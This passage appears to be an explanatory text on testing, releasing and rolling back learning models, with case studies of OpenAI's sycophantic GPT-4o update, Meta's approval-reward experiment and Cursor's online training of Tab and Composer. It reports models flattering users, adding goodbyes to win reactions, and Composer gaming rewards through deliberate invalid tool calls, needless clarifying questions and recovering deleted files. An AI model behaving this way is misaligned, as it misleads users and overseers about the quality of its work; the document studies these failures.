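The bank can keep a second stake that grows when the incumbent is right, and stop the trial if it reaches €10. A candidate at least as good as the incumbent then has at most a 10% chance of being rejected. A lower threshold makes sense for stopping than for release because ending a trial early usually does less harm than releasing a bad version. The bank should also pause the trial at once, without waiting for statistical proof, if the candidate crashes or the number of blocks doubles. If neither stake reaches its threshold within an agreed time, the incumbent stays.

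*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses such a test for an agent that edits its own settings, and gives each successive edit a smaller share of a total error budget. The paper says its statistical methods are well established but their combination in a self-editing agent is not proven safe. The agent may learn to exploit the error the test still allows, and each accepted edit changes the conditions under which the system judges the next one.

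### Going back to the old version

A rollback restores the incumbent if the new version causes harm after release. It requires the incumbent's saved parameters, the matching thresholds, the code that prepares its inputs, and data in a format it can still read. Rolling back an agent that writes its own tests also requires restoring the earlier tests. The bank should rehearse the switch before the release, because an untested rollback may fail when it is urgently needed.

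Rolling back also gives evidence about the cause. If the bank returns a random half of its customers to the old version and their error rate falls while the others' stays high, the update caused the errors. If both groups' error rates stay high, the bank should look for a change in fraud or a fault in the data that both versions use.

Wu and colleagues note that restoring a saved version may not recover the resources already used or the opportunities that a different series of updates would have offered. At the bank, the stolen money may be gone and criminals may have learned a new method. The candidate's decisions also remain in the data for the next model, so the bank needs to record which version made each decision and the probability that the payment would go through.

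## Two products that learn from their users

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and the programming tool Cursor both use models that their makers train partly on users' reactions. A live product supplies many reactions quickly, but it also gives a model many opportunities for reward hacking, which means raising its reward without doing its job better. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because the updated model flattered users, and Cursor's engineers have described two failures in their own coding model.

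### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. The model first learns from examples of good responses, then goes through reinforcement learning with rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory.

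The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward for approval gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If one change moves 20% of the weight to approval, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.86 to 0.64, so engineers who tested each such change separately would see no problem. After three of these changes together, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58.

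Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B results were also favourable. According to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

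Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. The company gave more weight to users' approval than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

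The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. Many soon complained about its absurd praise. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

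### Which evidence shared the reward's bias

Several of OpenAI's checks asked roughly the same question as the new reward, which was whether users liked the responses.

| Evidence | Did it share the reward's bias? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings in A/B tests | Yes, they were the same signal | Favourable |
| Users' choices between two responses | Largely, because they also measured what users liked | Favourable |
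| Daily return visits | Probably, because people may return for flattery | Favourable |
| Offline evaluations | Not necessarily, but none specifically tracked sycophancy | Favourable |
| Expert testers | No, they judged behaviour against OpenAI's written principles | Slightly off |
| Public complaints after release | No, they reached OpenAI outside the rating system | Sycophantic |

The first three results agreed, but they were not three independent confirmations. The offline evaluations would have missed sycophancy even if they had been completely independent of the ratings, because they did not test for it. The testers' judgment was subjective and imprecise, but it was the only evidence before release that pointed to the problem. Public complaints came from people who chose to speak up, so they revealed the problem but did not show how many users disliked the update.

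### Increasing the reward for approval in steps

Meta tested the effect of rewarding user approval more directly, by varying the weight of that reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which used the "Love" reactions that users can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's responses. Only about one response in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

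They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions that differed only in the weight of the new reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a separate model trained on expert annotators' preferences.

| Weight of the new reward | Love reactions per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
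| 0 | 1,000 | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

If Meta had counted only reactions, the third version would have won easily. But that version sometimes said goodbye after every message, even when the user had given no sign of leaving. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to receive a heart, because people often give one as they end a conversation. The model had therefore learned to say goodbye more often. Han and colleagues considered the second version a better balance.

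The model that predicted reactions had looked reliable beforehand because its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in Love reactions across ten earlier chatbot versions. But engineers had not trained any of those versions to raise those scores. The model also correctly predicted that the new versions would receive more reactions, but this was not evidence that they would be more helpful.

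A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of responses that a new user marked with a heart was also associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. An operator who checks ratings against return visits may therefore find that the two agree even when both favour the wrong behaviour.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Return visits would have been a poor measure of that satisfaction, since the withdrawn version had scored better on them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those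 outcomes, but the finding makes frequent use weak evidence of benefit.

In its second statement, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give expert testing more weight and allow behaviour problems to block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average score on fixed test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B results are stronger evidence because they come from a random sample of real responses. But if OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing, neither test would reveal sycophancy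 that the method overlooks. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that such training may eventually make sycophancy harder for users to notice, but accepts that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term.

Outside researchers also found some improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that ChatGPT was less sycophantic with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o and disagreed with users more often, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the default model again with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that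 this led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

More recent tests suggest that the problem persists across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that all the models it examined supported users' views more than they opposed them, and that sycophancy had not changed significantly among models released since 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 390 conversations designed to reveal sycophancy. Of the failures it cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test of single replies would miss most of them.

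*FIGS* also shows why an operator should measure more than sycophancy. When the researchers instructed the models to prioritise accuracy, sycophancy fell, but the models did worse on 110 conversations in which some validation was appropriate. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on these rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A company that counted only sycophantic answers would have seen the improvement but missed these added failures. A bank that counted wrongful blocks but not missed frauds would make the same mistake.

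### Cursor Tab learns when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains it on these decisions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

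0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if p is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 when p is 40% and −0.15 when p is 10%.

The training method is a form of reinforcement learning called policy gradient. It estimates how the average reward J changes with the model's parameters θ as

∇J(θ) = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)],

where R is the reward, s the current state of the code, a the model's action and π(a | s) the probability that the model takes that action. The average covers actions chosen by the current version, so results from an older version give a biased estimate. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users to collect fresh data, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

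The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Most of the benefit would then come from fewer interruptions. These are Cursor's own figures, and the reward also measures acceptance. They show that training changed the behaviour it targeted, but they don't establish whether the accepted code was better.

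Tab also has a form of the selective-label problem, because users can't accept or reject a suggestion the model withholds. The random variation that policy-gradient training needs can reveal some of these missing reactions, as a holdback does for blocked payments. But if the model almost never makes a certain type of suggestion, it will learn little about whether users would now want it.

### A new Composer every five hours

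Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. **Collect reactions.** The system records billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. **Compute rewards.** It converts signs of users' satisfaction or dissatisfaction into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's parameters.
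3. **Test the checkpoint.** Engineers run the adjusted model, called a checkpoint, through a set of evaluations to look for significant losses.
4. **Release it.** If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live and the cycle starts again.

Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. It tests new versions on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineering work. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company also tests code quality, responses to ambiguous requests and whether a model avoids editing when a user only asks a question. These tests do not depend on users' reactions to the new version, so they can reveal problems that the live reward misses. But on a five-hour cycle, Cursor could run them more than 30 times a week, and a rule that stops only significant losses can let small ones build up. Cursor regularly updates CursorBench, which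 reduces the problem of reusing the same tests but does not stop small losses from building up.

For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report three changes in A/B tests:

| Measure | Change | Possible overlap with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the user's code | +2.28% | Likely, because the reward partly depends on edits |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | Likely, because they are signs of user dissatisfaction |
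| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% | Unclear |

These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training uses signals of whether a user was happy or sad with a response. He declined to describe the reward used to train Composer 2, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much that reward overlaps with these measures. Latency does not depend on anyone's opinion, but a faster answer may not be a better one.

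If the first measure is the share of edits that persist, it could also mislead, because Composer could raise that share by avoiding difficult edits. The bank's candidate similarly raised its share of correct blocks by blocking fewer payments.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two failures in which Composer avoided negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never receive a negative reward.

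Suppose Composer makes invalid calls on 2% of attempts at a type of task it nearly always fails. Training makes valid attempts less likely because they fail, but it doesn't penalise invalid calls because they are discarded. If each round doubles the odds of an invalid call, their share reaches about 40% after five rounds, or roughly a day at Cursor's fastest pace. Discarding these failures also makes the remaining training data look better. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping invalid calls in the training data as negative examples.

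In the second failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage unnecessary questions. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. Composer then does best to ask a question whenever its chance of a good edit is below 50%, however clear the request. If an unnecessary question earns −0.2 instead, the threshold falls to 40%. A reward of zero for doing nothing makes sense for Tab, because the programmer can carry on typing. A Composer user has asked for work, so the reward needs to penalize doing nothing.

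### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training offers more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw anywhere between data collection and the reward calculation. But they argue that the hacking is harder to hide, because people who need working code will notice it, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just scores higher. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

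Evidence from a video recommender gives this argument some support. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compared training on users' direct feedback with training on a model that predicted it. Direct feedback increased watch time by 0.61%, and the predictive model increased it by 0.54%. The researchers say direct feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking, and removing the predictive model does remove one thing a recommender can exploit. But watch time is close to what the feedback rewards, so the result does not show that users were better off.

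The GPT-4o update is a counterexample to the broader argument. Real users tried the model before release, and their approval helped hide the problem. Cursor's experience also suggests that monitoring matters more than whether the users are real. Engineers caught the fall in Composer's editing by watching its edit rate. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how a later version, in simulated training, solved tasks by recovering deleted information from leftover files, which monitoring tools detected without any users.

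Live feedback is more useful for Composer than for ChatGPT because harm from Composer tends to appear sooner. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and code that does not run fails immediately. But a security flaw may stay hidden for six months, by which time Cursor could have released more than 800 further checkpoints. Tasks that run for hours in the background will also delay feedback, although Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer because users will judge the finished work. ChatGPT users may rate a response within seconds, but the effects of bad advice can take weeks to appear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, but a user could give a thumbs-up during such a conversation even if the chatbot was not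 helping.

Users also need a way to recognise the harm. A programmer can run the code, but someone whose business plan ChatGPT praises may have nothing to check the praise against. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who discovered flattery by comparing ChatGPT's answers with other chatbots, search results or books, or by pretending to be someone else. A company can turn the last method into a routine test that doesn't depend on whether anyone enjoyed the answer. It presents the same plan once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and measures how much the verdict changes.

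Finally, someone has to watch a quantity outside the reward and have the authority to act on it. Cursor changed its reward when Composer's edit rate fell. OpenAI knew about its testers' doubts before release but went ahead. Commercial pressure can make such warnings harder to act on. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

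The bank would face a similar conflict if it rewarded its fraud model for reducing complaints about blocked payments, because the model could cut complaints within a day by blocking fewer payments. Before training, the bank should commit to stopping the release if its random phone calls reveal more missed fraud, even if complaints have fallen.
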